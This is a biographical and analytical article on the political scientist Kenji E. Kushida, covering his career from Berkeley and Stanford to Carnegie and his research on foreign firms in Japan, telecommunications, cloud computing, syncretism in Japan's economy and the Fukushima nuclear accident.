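# Kenji E. Kushida: career and work, from Berkeley political economy to Japan research at Carnegie

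## Education, posts and institutions

Kenji E. Kushida is a political scientist who studies how politics, regulation and technology shape one another in Japan and Silicon Valley. His field is political economy, the study of how markets interact with politics and institutions. He earned his doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, worked at Stanford University for the next eleven years, and joined the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, DC, in February 2022. He has written in English and Japanese about foreign companies in Japan, telecommunications, cloud computing, the 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster, Japanese startups and artificial intelligence.

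The dates below come from the Canon Institute for Global Studies' profile, *Kenji Kushida*.

| Date | Degree or post |
|---|---|
| June 2001 | BA in economics and BA in East Asian studies, Stanford |
| June 2003 | MA in East Asian studies, Stanford |
| August 2010 | PhD in political science, UC Berkeley |
| September 2010 to June 2011 | Shorenstein Postdoctoral Fellow, Stanford |
| July 2011 to August 2014 | Takahashi Research Associate in Japanese Studies, Stanford |
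| August 2014 to January 2022 | Research scholar (or research associate), Japan Program, Stanford |
| February 2022 to the present | Senior fellow, Asia Program, Carnegie Endowment |

### Tokyo, Stanford and Berkeley

Kushida grew up in a bilingual environment in Tokyo, which he counts among his qualifications. In *New Scholar Spotlight* (2022), a statement Carnegie published when he arrived, he described himself as a bridge-builder between the United States and Japan who had learned early to see cultures as both an insider and an outsider.

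Before finishing his doctorate, Kushida wrote two books on this theme for general readers in Japan. His list of *Publications* gives their titles in English as *Biculturalism and the Japanese: Beyond English Linguistic Ability* (2006) and *International Schools: an Introduction* (2008). He published a revised e-book on international schools in 2013 and a new version of the first book, with Makiko Oku as co-author, in 2015. The new version has a subtitle about becoming a professional whom the world wants to hire. He also raises the theme in his dissertation, where he lists among the problems of foreign firms in Japan the scarcity of people who had both good English and the skill to deal with a head office abroad and with Japanese contacts at home.

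He was a student at Stanford during the rise of the internet, and in the 2022 statement he credits that period with setting the course of his career. His 2003 article in the *Stanford Journal of East Asian Affairs* was on a different subject, property rights in the Philippines under Ferdinand Marcos.

At Berkeley he wrote his dissertation, *Inside the Castle Gates* (2010), on how foreign companies deal with Japanese policymaking. Steven Vogel, a specialist in the reform of Japanese capitalism, chaired the committee. Kushida also worked as a graduate research associate at the Berkeley Roundtable on the International Economy (BRIE), a university research group. In the dissertation's acknowledgements he writes that a chance meeting led him to BRIE and that he owes his career trajectory to it.

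BRIE dates from 1982, and the political scientist John Zysman has co-directed it from the start, according to ITIF's profile, *John Zysman*. Georgetown University's *John Zysman* lists him as a co-founder. Kushida gives the same credit to Stephen Cohen, whom ITIF's *Stephen Cohen* describes as a professor of regional planning. Both men sat on Kushida's dissertation committee, along with T.J. Pempel, another scholar of Japan. The titles in eScholarship's *Recent brie items* (2026) show the group's interests. Laura Tyson and David Yoffie, for instance, wrote for it on the semiconductor trade, and Chalmers Johnson wrote on how Japan makes policy for high technology. This work dealt with both governments and industries, so a political science student at BRIE could expect to learn a good deal about networks and chips.

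### Stanford

The Walter H. Shorenstein Asia-Pacific Research Center (APARC) is a Stanford centre for research on Asia. It takes on postdoctoral fellows, holds talks and conferences, and publishes working papers and books. The Japan Program is its unit for research on Japan.

Kushida joined Shorenstein APARC as a postdoctoral fellow and became Takahashi Research Associate the following year. According to the centre's notice, *Kushida named Takahashi Research Associate*, his new role included coordinating its Japan events, among them an annual dialogue held with partners in Kyoto. He was also writing a book based on his research into foreign investment and co-editing a volume on political economy.

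Sources differ on his title at Shorenstein APARC after 2014. APARC's profile, *Kenji E. Kushida*, and Carnegie both use "research scholar", while the Canon Institute lists him as a "Research Associate". APARC is the better authority because it employed him. He also taught as an adjunct lecturer and led the Silicon Valley–New Japan Project, which brought large Japanese firms together with Silicon Valley companies.

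### Carnegie

The Carnegie Endowment does research on international affairs for people who make or influence policy. Besides its Washington headquarters, it has centres in Brussels, Berlin, Beirut and New Delhi, and a China centre that operates in Singapore and Beijing. Kushida wrote when he joined that he would be based mainly at its new Silicon Valley office, so changing employers did not take him away from the region he studies.

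Kushida's post at Carnegie is in the Asia Program, which covers China, Japan and the Korean peninsula. The "Japan Program" is a Stanford unit; Carnegie has no separate program of that name. In June 2026, the Carnegie Endowment's profile page, *Kenji Kushida*, still listed him as a senior fellow for Japan studies, directing research under the theme "Innovative Japan, Global Japan", including the Japan–Silicon Valley Innovation Initiative. Much of what Washington institutes publish on Japan concerns defence, such as Carnegie's *The Two Logics Driving Japan's Security Policy* (Sahashi, 2026), which discusses Tokyo's revision of its three strategic documents. Kushida studies companies and technologies, which are less common subjects there. He made a similar point in 2022, when he called collaboration between Silicon Valley and Japan underappreciated "especially in the policy world".

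Researchers at a university centre such as APARC write largely for other academics, who review their articles before a journal publishes them. A think tank has no degree students, and its staff write for officials, legislators, journalists and companies, usually at shorter length and with recommendations. Carnegie takes no institutional position on policy and publishes its fellows' views as their own.

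Universities and think tanks overlap in practice. BRIE is part of a university, but RePEc's directory of economics institutions classes it as a think tank in the entry *Berkeley Roundtable on the International Economy (BRIE)*. Kushida's Stanford project aimed to connect academic knowledge with company strategy and policy, an aim a think tank could also have adopted. His move to Carnegie in 2022 changed his main audience more than his habits. He promised Carnegie that he would analyze AI and global cloud platforms for policy discussions in Washington, and he had been publishing on the cloud since 2010.

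### Outside roles

Besides his post at Carnegie, Kushida is an international research fellow at the Canon Institute for Global Studies, a think tank in Tokyo, and a senior advisor at Macro Advisory Partners, a global advisory firm. The United States-Japan Foundation's *Kenji Kushida* lists all three posts. According to Macro Advisory Partners' *Kenji E. Kushida*, he advises companies and government. This work is relevant when he recommends a course to either, though it is common among think-tank fellows.

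The rest are memberships and fellowships, most of them in networks that connect Japan with the United States:

- the US-Japan Leadership Program, in which he took part in 2014 and 2015;
- the Mansfield Foundation's Network for the Future;
- the David Rockefeller Fellows programme of the Trilateral Commission, a forum for political and business leaders from North America, Europe and Asia, of which he is an alumnus;
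- the G1 Next Generation Leaders.

He has also been a trustee of the Japan ICU Foundation. Carnegie's *Kenji Kushida* page lists him as a current trustee, while Macro Advisory Partners lists him as a former one. Neither page gives dates, so Carnegie's may be outdated.

### Japan's postwar economy and the reforms of the 1990s

In most of his writing on Japan, Kushida assumes some knowledge of the country's postwar economic system and what happened to it in the 1990s. He recounts this history in his dissertation, drawing on a large literature by others. Scholars who compare types of capitalism usually group Japan with Germany as "coordinated" market economies, where firms, banks and the state decide together many things that are left to competition in the United States or Britain.

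The government influenced industry mainly through finance. Japanese companies depended on banks for money, and officials could direct bank lending towards the industries they wanted to grow, provided the banks followed their advice. Foreign-owned banks might not have done so, so the government kept foreign capital out with strong controls that lasted until the 1970s. It also protected young manufacturing industries from foreign competitors, and the closed market later allowed Japanese firms to charge high prices at home and use the money to expand abroad. These barriers kept foreign investment very low. Kushida, citing Pempel, reports that in the 1950s American companies invested less in Japan than in Colombia, Peru or the Philippines.

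The Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), which governed from 1955 to 2009 with one short break, also had electoral reasons to restrict foreign firms. It gave public works contracts to construction and transport firms and received votes and funds in return. Bid-rigging was common, and a large foreign contractor could have disrupted the arrangement. Small shopkeepers supported the party too, which gave it a reason to restrict big foreign retailers.

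Several other institutions also kept foreign multinationals from owning or controlling operations in Japan. One was the *keiretsu*, a group of companies that held one another's shares, which made it hard for an outsider to buy any of them. In 1966 the government revised the Commercial Code to make such cross-shareholding easier, and between the early 1960s and about 1974 it nearly doubled within the groups. By the time the law let foreigners buy Japanese companies, few were available.

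A company also had a "main bank", which would normally rescue it from failure but could send in its own managers if things went badly. Sumitomo Bank did this at the carmaker Mazda in 1975, after the oil shock. The Ministry of Finance treated banks in much the same way under the "convoy system", named after a fleet that sails at the speed of its slowest ship. Banks followed the ministry's informal guidance, and the ministry kept them from failing, if necessary by arranging a merger. No major financial institution went bankrupt in Japan between the war and the late 1990s. Distressed firms therefore rarely came up for sale, which left foreign buyers with one less way to enter the market.

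Under Japan's system of long-term employment, large companies hired graduates straight from university, paid them little at first and more with each year of service, and kept them until retirement. Small and medium-sized firms, with around 60 percent of the workforce, did not offer this. But the system drew the best graduates to the big Japanese employers and left hardly any market for people in mid-career. Kushida describes how a foreign subsidiary could get into a vicious circle. Unable to promise lifelong jobs, it hired weaker staff and lost money. Headquarters then sent a new chief who dismissed many of them, which made the next round of recruitment harder still. IBM Japan avoided this by adopting seniority pay and lifetime employment itself, and by the 1990s graduates ranked it among the most attractive employers in the country.

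Capital controls were aimed at foreigners, and cross-shareholding partly was, but long-term employment came out of a domestic political bargain. This distinction matters for Kushida's argument because it explains why Japan remained so difficult for foreign companies after the government had lifted most formal restrictions.

The bubble in Japanese asset prices burst in 1990, and a decade of slow or negative growth followed. The main banks were already weak because their best customers had begun to raise money more cheaply on the capital markets. That left the banks with their worst customers and with huge household deposits on which they still owed interest. They made riskier loans, many of which went bad, and by the late 1990s they were struggling to meet the international requirement that a bank hold capital equal to 8 percent of its risk-weighted assets.

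The government then gave up the convoy system. It let Hokkaido Takushoku Bank fail, followed by the Long Term Credit Bank, the brokerage Yamaichi Securities and several insurers. Yamaichi had about 7,700 employees when it collapsed in 1997. The American firm Merrill Lynch hired some 2,000 of them, and most of the others had to look for work. This gave foreign employers a wider choice of experienced Japanese staff than they had ever had. Nissan's main bank could not rescue the carmaker, which turned to Renault of France.

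Regulators in finance and telecommunications moved from deciding in advance who could compete and how to policing competition after the fact. In 1999 a rule change weakened cross-shareholding as a defence against hostile bids, and a 2001 law limited the shares that banks could own. Cross-held shares fell from 15 percent of all shares in 1990 to 7.2 percent in 2002. Foreign ownership of the Tokyo stock market rose from 5.3 percent by value in 1987 to 28 percent in 2007, although most of this investment came from funds that did not seek to run the companies. Courts and legislators made it easier to dismiss workers in the early 2000s. By 2008, according to Tokyo University's newspaper, more of the university's law graduates were joining foreign brokerages than the Ministry of Finance and the financial regulator combined.

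Parts of the old system survived, however. Less profitable firms that still relied on bank loans kept their cross-shareholdings. Japanese companies in general took on more temporary staff, but Toyota and Canon strengthened their commitment to long-term employment for core workers because they thought it gave them an advantage over competitors. Construction and transport, where the LDP had the most to lose, stayed largely closed to foreign firms.

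## The Berkeley dissertation and research with BRIE

Kushida's dissertation, *Inside the Castle Gates*, examines how the foreign companies that arrived in Japan in the 1990s affected policymaking once they had entered. Most scholars of Japan's reforms had ended their accounts with the companies' arrival. The castle of the title is the postwar economy, which foreign firms had used pressure from their home governments to enter. Kushida asked what they did once they no longer needed that pressure.

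Kushida writes in the acknowledgements that he chose Berkeley to study with Steven Vogel, his committee chair. He thanks John Zysman of BRIE as a mentor who "opened more doors than I would have dreamed possible". Kushida had been writing for BRIE since at least 2005, the date of his *BRIE Working Paper 170*. For the dissertation, he interviewed ministry officials and businesspeople in Japan and also drew on press reports and earlier books.

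### Clock speeds and political strategies

Until 1995 the stock of foreign direct investment in Japan, meaning investment that gives a foreign owner real influence over management, never exceeded 0.4 percent of GDP. It reached 1.1 percent in 2000 and 2.8 percent in 2007, still very low compared with the 2000 figures of 13 percent in the United States and 35 percent in Britain. Kushida argues that such statistics understate the foreign presence because they leave out money that a subsidiary borrows locally and, in Japan's case, profits that it reinvests. National totals also hide how many of the new foreign firms entered banking, insurance, telecommunications and other industries that the government had long protected.

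Once inside, some foreign firms pursued disruptive strategies, defying the established ways of making policy. They ignored ministries' informal guidance, exploited loopholes or walked out of industry associations. Others pursued insider strategies and worked through the established ways, joining the associations, sitting on government advisory councils and looking for Japanese allies.

Kushida explains the difference with corporate clock speed, an idea he adapted from the management scholar Charles Fine. Clock speed is how fast a firm's products, processes and organisation change relative to other firms or industries. For example, a billion-dollar chip factory is obsolete within a few years, while a car factory that cost as much can still be useful after twenty.

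A fast firm has a short time horizon, so it values a windfall this year above a ministry's goodwill ten years from now. In some cases it will even risk expulsion from the country. A slow firm has less chance of a windfall and more to lose from a quarrel. Kushida expects either kind of foreign firm to act as an insider or keep a low profile unless a policy threatens its main business or offers it a large profit.

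The reforms of the 1990s made defiance cheaper, because officials who no longer decided in advance who could compete had fewer favours to withhold.

The main cases in the dissertation run from the fastest sector to the slowest:

| Sector | What sets its speed | Issue | What foreign firms did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment funds | Plans to sell at a profit within five years | A right to sell bad loans to the state | Shinsei Bank used the right despite government pressure |
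| Securities firms | Rivals copy new products within weeks | An industry-wide fund to protect investors | Set up a separate fund of their own |
| Insurers | Long policies that depend on trust | Higher contributions to a fund for policyholders | Voted as a bloc in the industry association |
| Telecommunications carriers | Networks that take years to build | Higher fees for using the former monopoly's network | Joined a lawsuit led by a Japanese competitor |
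| Drug makers | Years of research and clinical trials | More frequent cuts in official drug prices | Built a coalition with Japanese doctors and wholesalers |

### A failed bank and a drug price cut

Shinsei Bank was formerly the Long Term Credit Bank, which the government had nationalised after it failed. Investors led by Ripplewood, an American fund, bought and renamed it. Their contract contained a "put option" that allowed Shinsei, for three years, to sell the government any loan that had lost more than 20 percent of its value. Officials at the Bank of Japan had devised this clause to reduce the risk in Shinsei's loans without having to ask parliament for a new law.

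In the summer of 2000, the department store chain Sogo asked Shinsei to forgive 98 billion yen, about half of what it owed the bank. The Industrial Bank of Japan, Sogo's other main bank, had arranged the rescue in the customary way, and the government pressed Shinsei to join. But if Shinsei forgave part of the debt, it would lose the right to sell the rest. The bank refused, and passed loans of about 200 billion yen ($2 billion) to the state's Deposit Insurance Corporation. Sogo, which had over 10,000 employees, went bankrupt.

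Politicians called hearings in the Diet, Japan's parliament. Goldman Sachs, which had advised the government on the sale, did not attend after its lawyers concluded that the Diet could not force it to testify. In December 2001 the financial regulator ordered Shinsei to lend more to small companies and named four of them. Shinsei cited its contract in reply. By the time its option to return bad loans ran out, the bank had returned more than 1 trillion yen of them. Ripplewood had paid 121 billion yen for the bank and by 2005 had delivered about 270 billion yen to its investors.

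Kushida takes many of these details from *Saving the Sun*, a book by the journalist Gillian Tett. His most telling comparison, between Ripplewood and JP Morgan, also comes from the book. JP Morgan, a bank with a longer time horizon, had considered buying the Long Term Credit Bank before Ripplewood did, but it withdrew when it learned of the possible put option because it feared for its reputation. Ripplewood went ahead with the purchase despite the same clause.

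Change came much more slowly among the drug makers. In 1985 only two of the 34 officers of the Japan Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association came from foreign-owned firms or joint ventures. By 2007, ten of the 38 companies that supplied its officers were foreign. Over those years the association's positions moved towards those of the foreign companies.

In 2006 the government's expert council on health insurance announced that it would cut the official prices of medicines every year instead of every two years. Foreign firms stood to lose the most because the prices of their newer products tended to fall faster. They had tried for years to use American and European diplomacy to stop price cuts, without success. The government had to save money somewhere, and the Japan Medical Association, which represents doctors, had more political power than the drug industry.

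This time the American and European drug associations allied with Japanese manufacturers and wholesalers, and then won over the doctors. Many members of the Medical Association ran small clinics that bought medicines in small quantities, so frequent price changes would have raised their costs. The ministry dropped the plan. American trade negotiators had also objected to it, so it is hard to say how much the coalition achieved by itself. Kushida admits that the effect of foreign firms is harder to isolate in this sector than in finance. Their influence also had limits. In 2007 the companies asked for a seat on the pricing council and did not get one.

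### Rival explanations and the limits of the evidence

Kushida rejects three other explanations for the pattern: how tightly foreign managers controlled the Japanese company, how heavily the state regulated the sector, and how large the foreign presence in it was. His best evidence comes from comparisons within a single sector, where the regulator stays the same. In one such comparison, clock speed seems to have mattered more than nationality. Willcom, a mobile phone company controlled by the American fund Carlyle, sought radio spectrum in 2007 by presenting its technology as a Japanese invention. Softbank, a Japanese firm with a much faster clock speed, had sought spectrum in 2004 by attacking the ministry in full-page newspaper advertisements, prompting some 30,000 public comments, and filing a lawsuit.

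But Carlyle is an investment fund, the type of owner that Kushida ranks as fastest. He notes that Carlyle tends to keep its companies longer than other funds do. That may be true, but it explains Carlyle's behaviour by the owner's time horizon rather than the industry's speed. Kushida also infers that Ripplewood's horizon had lengthened, because it hired former officials and tried to become an insider after making its profit from Shinsei. These explanations are circular if the main evidence for a firm's time horizon is its behaviour.

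Aozora Bank is also an awkward case. It too had failed, and its buyers, led by Softbank, obtained the same put option. But Aozora used the option sparingly, and its president promised to consult the 93 regional banks in the ownership group before forcing any borrower into bankruptcy. Kushida attributes the lack of conflict partly to the lack of a windfall. The regional banks' caution seems a better explanation, and it fits his theory.

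Kushida measures clock speed only roughly. Fine had estimated how long products, production processes and organisations last in various industries. He classed pharmaceuticals as "medium", with products lasting 7 to 15 years, and aircraft and ships as slow. Kushida can still rank drug makers as the slowest of the sectors he compares, because he needs only their relative order. But the version of Fine's table in the dissertation includes no financial industry, so for the fast end of the ranking Kushida relies on descriptions of quick imitation, high staff turnover and large bonuses tied to short-term results. He argues that differences this large don't need finer measurement. That is reasonable for a buyout fund and a drug company, but less so for sectors closer together in the ranking, such as banks and insurers.

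The argument also has to allow for disruptive firms. American consumer lenders in Japan were relatively fast and faced ruin in 2006, when a Supreme Court ruling and a new law lowered the interest they could charge. With no loophole left, they lobbied unsuccessfully and closed most of their branches.

Japan was an extreme case because it had so few foreign companies for so long. This makes it useful for studying how such companies can influence policy, but one country is not enough to establish how common the pattern is. Kushida expects the companies' tactics to vary with each country's institutions. He thinks the finding most likely to hold elsewhere is that foreign firms do not simply push a host country towards American-style capitalism, because those that succeed as insiders acquire a stake in the existing system. He calls the resulting mixture of old and new practices in Japan syncretism.

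Six years later another Berkeley student, Govella (2016), returned to the subject in *Permeable Policymaking*, with Pempel as chair and Vogel on the committee. She studied agriculture, pharmaceuticals, insurance, and information and communications technology, and argued that the way each sector had opened to the world determined the allies and tactics available to foreign firms. In agriculture, which had hardly opened, foreign producers still worked through their own governments. Where Japanese interests were divided, foreign firms could form coalitions with one side.

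Govella agrees with Kushida that foreign drug makers became insiders. The 2006 price dispute fits her account at least as well as his, since the companies won only after finding a powerful domestic ally. She also found that foreign firms already established in Japan sometimes tried to keep out newcomers, including other foreign firms. Clock speed does not predict whom a company will oppose, but it helps explain, better than the sector's history does, why two companies in the same market can treat the same ministry so differently.

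### Telecommunications

Kushida continued to list BRIE as an affiliation after moving to Stanford, and his articles on telecommunications take the same approach of tracing how political decisions affect competition. In *Leading without Followers* (2011), he asked why Japan's telecommunications industry sold so little of its advanced technology abroad when Japanese carmakers sold so much.

Japanese firms had almost 80 percent of the American mobile phone market in the late 1980s and about 20 percent by 1996, and by 2006 all the major Japanese firms had left. Meanwhile, the phones they sold in Japan grew more sophisticated. Japan also had a thriving market for mobile phone services and games almost a decade before Apple opened its App Store. By 2000 it had installed 9.6 million household lines of ISDN, an early digital telephone service, compared with 1.9 million in the United States. DSL then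 offered much faster connections over ordinary copper telephone wires, and the investment in ISDN lost most of its value. The Japanese press and public compared the country's phones to the animals of the Galapagos Islands, which evolved in isolation.

Kushida traces the isolation to how Japan handled Nippon Telegraph and Telephone (NTT), the state telephone monopoly. American courts had broken up AT&T, separating its telephone services from its laboratories and factories. Japan partly privatised NTT in 1985 but kept it whole, and NTT's large research budget let it set the industry's technical direction. The ministry chose which competitors could enter and focused mainly on domestic service. Manufacturers competed by building what the Japanese carriers wanted, and succeeding at this made their products less suitable for other buyers.

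Incompatible technical standards do not explain what happened after 2001, when Japan introduced third-generation mobile networks on global standards. Other countries built theirs several years later, partly because the technology bubble had burst. By then Japanese phones were full of expensive features that worked only with Japanese services. The iPhone is weaker evidence for the argument, because it surprised established phone makers everywhere. Akiike (2017), in *Establishing Galapagos Ke-tai's Dominant Industrial Design*, adds that the companies had settled on a folding phone suited to email, and that this design hindered their move to smartphones.

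In *Entrepreneurship in Japan's ICT Sector* (2012), Kushida turned to a success, the spread of broadband in Japan. The country had 211 DSL lines at the end of 1999 and more than 10 million in 2003. A broadband subscription then cost an average of $24 a month, compared with $33 in the United States. Start-ups and outsiders brought about these changes. Tokyo Metallic Communications offered the first commercial DSL service, and Softbank halved prices in 2001, which forced NTT to follow.

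In Kushida's view, NTT could have driven out the newcomers if the ministry had only deregulated. The ministry first opened the market and then wrote new rules that protected them, mainly because a younger generation of officials preferred policing competition to managing it, and less because companies lobbied for it. In mobile services the protection was accidental, because the isolation that trapped the phone makers also kept global software companies away from Japan's young content firms. When smartphones arrived, those firms lost that protection but gained a route to foreign customers.

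Japan's fast broadband had a similar Galapagos problem. By the early 2000s, a household in a Japanese city could buy a fibre connection at least twenty times faster than typical American broadband for a similar price, but it was unclear how people or companies would use the extra speed.

### The algorithmic revolution and the cloud

Zysman and Kushida were also studying how computers change services, where productivity had long been hard to raise. They used the term "algorithmic revolution" for the conversion of service work into rules that computers can carry out, as when a bank replaces a loan officer's judgement with a formula for the risk of default. Once a task exists as rules, a company can automate it, move it to another country or combine it with other tasks, while people continue to do the parts that are hard to express as rules. Kushida developed the idea with Zysman, Jonathan Murray,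 Stuart Feldman and Niels Christian Nielsen in *The Digital Transformation of Services*, a 2010 BRIE working paper.

Rules and institutions affect how far the change goes. Kushida and Zysman argue that the first companies to make bold use of information technology did so because governments had liberalised their markets and exposed them to intense competition. Labour institutions also mattered because they made it easier or harder for companies to reorganise.

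Kushida, Murray and Zysman defined cloud computing as the delivery of storage, processing and networking to users when, where and in the quantity they want, at a cost that depends only on use. Customers rent capacity in a distant data centre and need not know which machine they are using. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were the main providers at the time.

Their central idea was that computing had moved from scarcity to abundance. When processors and memory were expensive, programmers tailored software to a particular machine, and firms such as Oracle and Cisco could charge high prices for getting the most out of the hardware. As hardware became cheap, users could spare some of it to run an extra layer of software that lets many programs share many machines. Google filled its data centres with ordinary computers, expected some to break down, and wrote software that worked around the failures.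 This let it offer 1 gigabyte of email storage in 2004, when Microsoft's Hotmail offered 2 megabytes.

They concluded that basic hardware would become a commodity, with profits moving to the software running on it, and that the greatest gains would come after large companies had reorganised themselves around the new technology. Factories had needed almost fifty years to benefit fully from electricity because owners at first just replaced the steam engine with a motor and left the machines where they were.

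The consequences were less comfortable for governments, because a few American companies, subject to American law, would own computing infrastructure on which other economies depended. A country could build its own data centres, but they might be out of date before they opened. The authors also advised against regulating the cloud as a public utility too early, because providers have to tailor cloud services to each use, while electricity is the same for every customer.

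Much of this has come true. The same three American companies still lead the market outside China, and their legal position became as contentious as the authors expected. In 2018 Congress confirmed that American authorities could demand data that American providers stored abroad. Two years later the European Union's highest court struck down an agreement on sending personal data to the United States, because of American surveillance.

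The forecast about hardware has proved less accurate. Ordinary storage and processing stayed cheap, but the growth of AI made the most advanced chips scarce again. Nvidia, which designs many of them, earned very high profits by selling chips closely matched to its own software, much as Oracle and Cisco had once done with their products. Governments that wanted their own AI capacity went back to paying for national data centres.

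## Stanford: Japan's mixed economy, Fukushima and Silicon Valley

Kushida spent his first years at Stanford studying why Japan's economy had changed so unevenly since the 1990s and how its government had handled the Fukushima nuclear accident. From 2014 he also ran the Silicon Valley–New Japan Project, and more of his writing was for business readers.

### Syncretism

Syncretism usually means the merging of religions or cultures. Kushida borrowed the word in his dissertation, and at Stanford he and Kay Shimizu, a political scientist at Columbia University, applied it to the whole Japanese economy. In *Syncretism in Japan's Political Economy Since the 1990s*, they define it as new ideas, organisations and practices that combine and coexist with older ones. Some companies, for example, run two employment systems at once. One group of employees has seniority pay and strong job security, while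 another starts on higher pay with less security.

The definition comes from the opening chapter of *Syncretism*, which the two edited with Jean Oi, a Stanford specialist in Chinese politics. The book grew out of a 2006 conference on China, South Korea and Japan, which also led to one volume each on China and South Korea (Kushida, Shimizu and Oi, 2013). The project examined a claim by Peter Hall and David Soskice, who developed the "varieties of capitalism" theory, that firms are the main drivers of change in an economic system. The editors concluded that politics had mattered more in all three countries. In Japan, politicians changed the rules and companies reorganised in response.

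Kushida and Shimizu argued against two common views, one of which was that Japan, having deregulated, would converge on the American model. Harald Conrad's chapter on pay is good evidence against this view. He found that performance counted for more than it used to, but seniority still mattered for blue-collar workers and for white-collar staff up to a certain managerial level.

The other view, that Japan had simply stagnated, left out the changes of the 2000s, which the Japanese press and public called the "second lost decade". In those years foreign firms moved into banking and insurance, and Softbank, Rakuten and Uniqlo grew into global corporations. The government had also broken up the Ministry of Finance, and new rules made obsolete the "MOF handlers" whom banks had employed just to cultivate the ministry's officials.

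Kushida and Shimizu argued in the book, and in a 2013 article for the *Socio-Economic Review*, that some financial institutions seized the new opportunities, others kept their old strategies, and others became hybrids. Their chapter also uses the postal system to show how such a mixture comes about.

Japan's post office also ran an enormous savings bank and a life insurance business. For decades the state used the savings to pay for public works, and local postmasters campaigned for the LDP. Junichiro Koizumi, prime minister from 2001 to 2006, wanted to privatise all of it. When the upper house rejected his bill in August 2005, he called a lower house election, expelled the LDP members who had voted against him and ran new candidates in their districts. He won by a landslide, and the bill passed in October. It divided the post office into separate companies and required the sale of the bank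 and the insurer by 2017.

Koizumi's successors let the expelled members back into the party. The Democratic Party of Japan (DPJ) took power in 2009, in coalition with a small party that opponents of postal privatisation had founded, and froze the share sales. In April 2012 parliament revised the law to recombine the mail and post office companies and replace the 2017 deadline with a promise to sell the bank and the insurer as soon as possible. Both listed on the stock exchange in 2015, but ten years later their parent company, whose largest shareholder is the government, still held large stakes in them.

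Kushida and Shimizu call this sequence "syncretization". A strong leader pushes a reform past powerful interest groups without destroying them. Once the political impetus fades, the groups slow the reform or reverse part of it, leaving the country with a mix of the old system and the new.

Kushida and Shimizu also use this sequence to answer the charge that syncretism is only descriptive. The label alone predicts very little, because nearly every economy mixes old and new practices. But the political mechanism implies that a reform that depends on one leader's popularity will partly unravel after the leader leaves office, if its opponents keep their votes and organisation. This prediction is testable, but not on cases such as the post office, because Kushida and Shimizu derived it from them. It also doesn't specify how much of a reform will survive.

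Ulrike Schaede, a professor of Japanese business at the University of California and a contributor to the book, sees the old practices differently. She argues that legal changes between 1998 and 2006 permanently transformed corporate strategy. In her view, main banks, *keiretsu* groups and cross-shareholdings had lost their purpose and survived through inertia. She thinks they even encouraged change, because they showed competitive firms what to avoid. Kushida and Shimizu treat her findings as part of syncretism, but her account, unlike theirs, implies that the old practices should fade away.

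Cross-shareholdings have kept shrinking, while large firms have mostly kept long-term employment for their core staff. Politics may explain the difference, because from 2015 the government pressed companies to justify holding one another's shares but put no comparable pressure on long-term employment. If so, this would support Kushida and Shimizu's mechanism, even where Schaede was right about the outcome.

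Kushida edited a second book in 2013, *Japan under the DPJ*, with Phillip Lipscy, a Stanford political scientist. According to Shorenstein APARC's *Information Technology*, the book examines why the DPJ rose so fast, changed so little policy and fell after three years. The chapters range from candidate recruitment and the electoral system to transport, security and the response to Fukushima. Kushida and Shimizu argue that policy changed little because the DPJ courted rural voters with money, as the LDP did, and was then held back by infighting. They also point out that the LDP won its December 2012 landslide with about as many votes as it received when it lost in 2009.

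### The Fukushima nuclear accident

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant off from the electricity grid. The tsunami that followed flooded most of the backup generators, so the operators could no longer cool the reactors, and three of the six melted down. Kushida, who was in the United States, later said he had desperately wanted to help and came to think that an objective analysis was the most useful thing he could offer.

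His first study, *Japan's Fukushima Nuclear Disaster* (Kushida, 2012), began as a conference report for the director of Shorenstein APARC. The center announced the study in June 2012 in *New Stanford report revisits Fukushima, suggests reform*. Kushida used testimony to the Diet and other new Japanese sources to reconstruct the first few days of the disaster for readers of English. He traced the problems in those days to weaknesses in nuclear oversight and recommended reorganising both the regulators and the electric power industry.

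The next study, *The Fukushima disaster and Japan's nuclear plant vulnerability in comparative perspective* (Lipscy, Kushida and Incerti, 2013), examined whether other plants were as exposed. The researchers started with the Japanese plants that the earthquake and tsunami had affected. What happened early on depended on the height of the plant, the height of the sea wall, and the location and condition of the backup generators. Greater height or waterproof generators could have prevented the disaster or made it less severe. The researchers then collected the same information for 89 coastal nuclear plants around the world and compared it with the heights that waves had previously reached nearby.

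Japanese plants were relatively unprotected by international standards, though protection varied a good deal. At several plants, the average historical tsunami had been higher than the sea wall, the plant and the generators, and Fukushima Daiichi was not the worst. Older plants and those owned by the largest utilities (Tokyo Electric, or TEPCO, Kansai Electric and Chubu Electric) were poorly protected. The largest utilities could best afford sea walls, so a lack of money probably doesn't explain this.

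The United States came second to Japan in the number of inadequately protected plants. The researchers were most concerned about four on the East Coast, and journalists repeated this warning in National Geographic's *San Onofre Nuclear Generating Station*. Plants there are about 20 feet above sea level on average, but the 1938 New England hurricane raised the sea by as much as 25 to 30 feet.

American plants may look safer in this comparison than they are, because tsunami records go back only about 350 years in the United States, compared with about 2,000 in East Asia. But American operators had generally made their backup power watertight after the attacks of September 2001, which removed the weakness that proved disastrous at Fukushima.

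Other researchers agreed that the accident was avoidable. In *The Fukushima accident was preventable*, Synolakis and Kânoğlu found that planners had grossly underestimated the size of the earthquake that could strike the region. The Carnegie Endowment (2012), which Kushida joined ten years later, blamed TEPCO and the regulator for not following international best practice.

Kushida's most controversial claim was a defence of Naoto Kan, the DPJ prime minister during the accident, whom critics accused of micromanagement, late evacuations and chaotic press conferences. In a 2014 article in *Japanese Political Economy*, Kushida argued that Kan had, as he put it in Shorenstein APARC's *Fukushima*, "in some sense, saved Japan from a far worse disaster". He had compared the reports of the official and private inquiries, TEPCO and the nuclear agencies, and interviewed key observers.

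Kushida defends Kan on two grounds. First, Kan inherited emergency procedures that the LDP had created during its decades in power, which Kushida judged "drastically inadequate" for planning or carrying out an evacuation. Second, nobody was clearly in charge as the crisis grew. Kan understood how much worse it could get, so he took control from TEPCO and the bureaucracy and put the government into emergency mode, which made it possible, for example, to keep pumping water onto the hot reactors. Kushida concedes that Kan's abrasive manner alienated many of the people he worked with, but doesn't think it made the crisis measurably worse.

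The commission the Diet appointed to investigate the accident thought that it did. After more than 900 hours of hearings and interviews with 1,167 people, it concluded that direct intervention by Kan's office had "disrupted the chain of command" (quoted in UPI, 2012). TEPCO made a similar complaint, according to Eco-Business' *TEPCO compiled final report on Fukushima nuclear accident*, but the company had an interest in sharing the blame.

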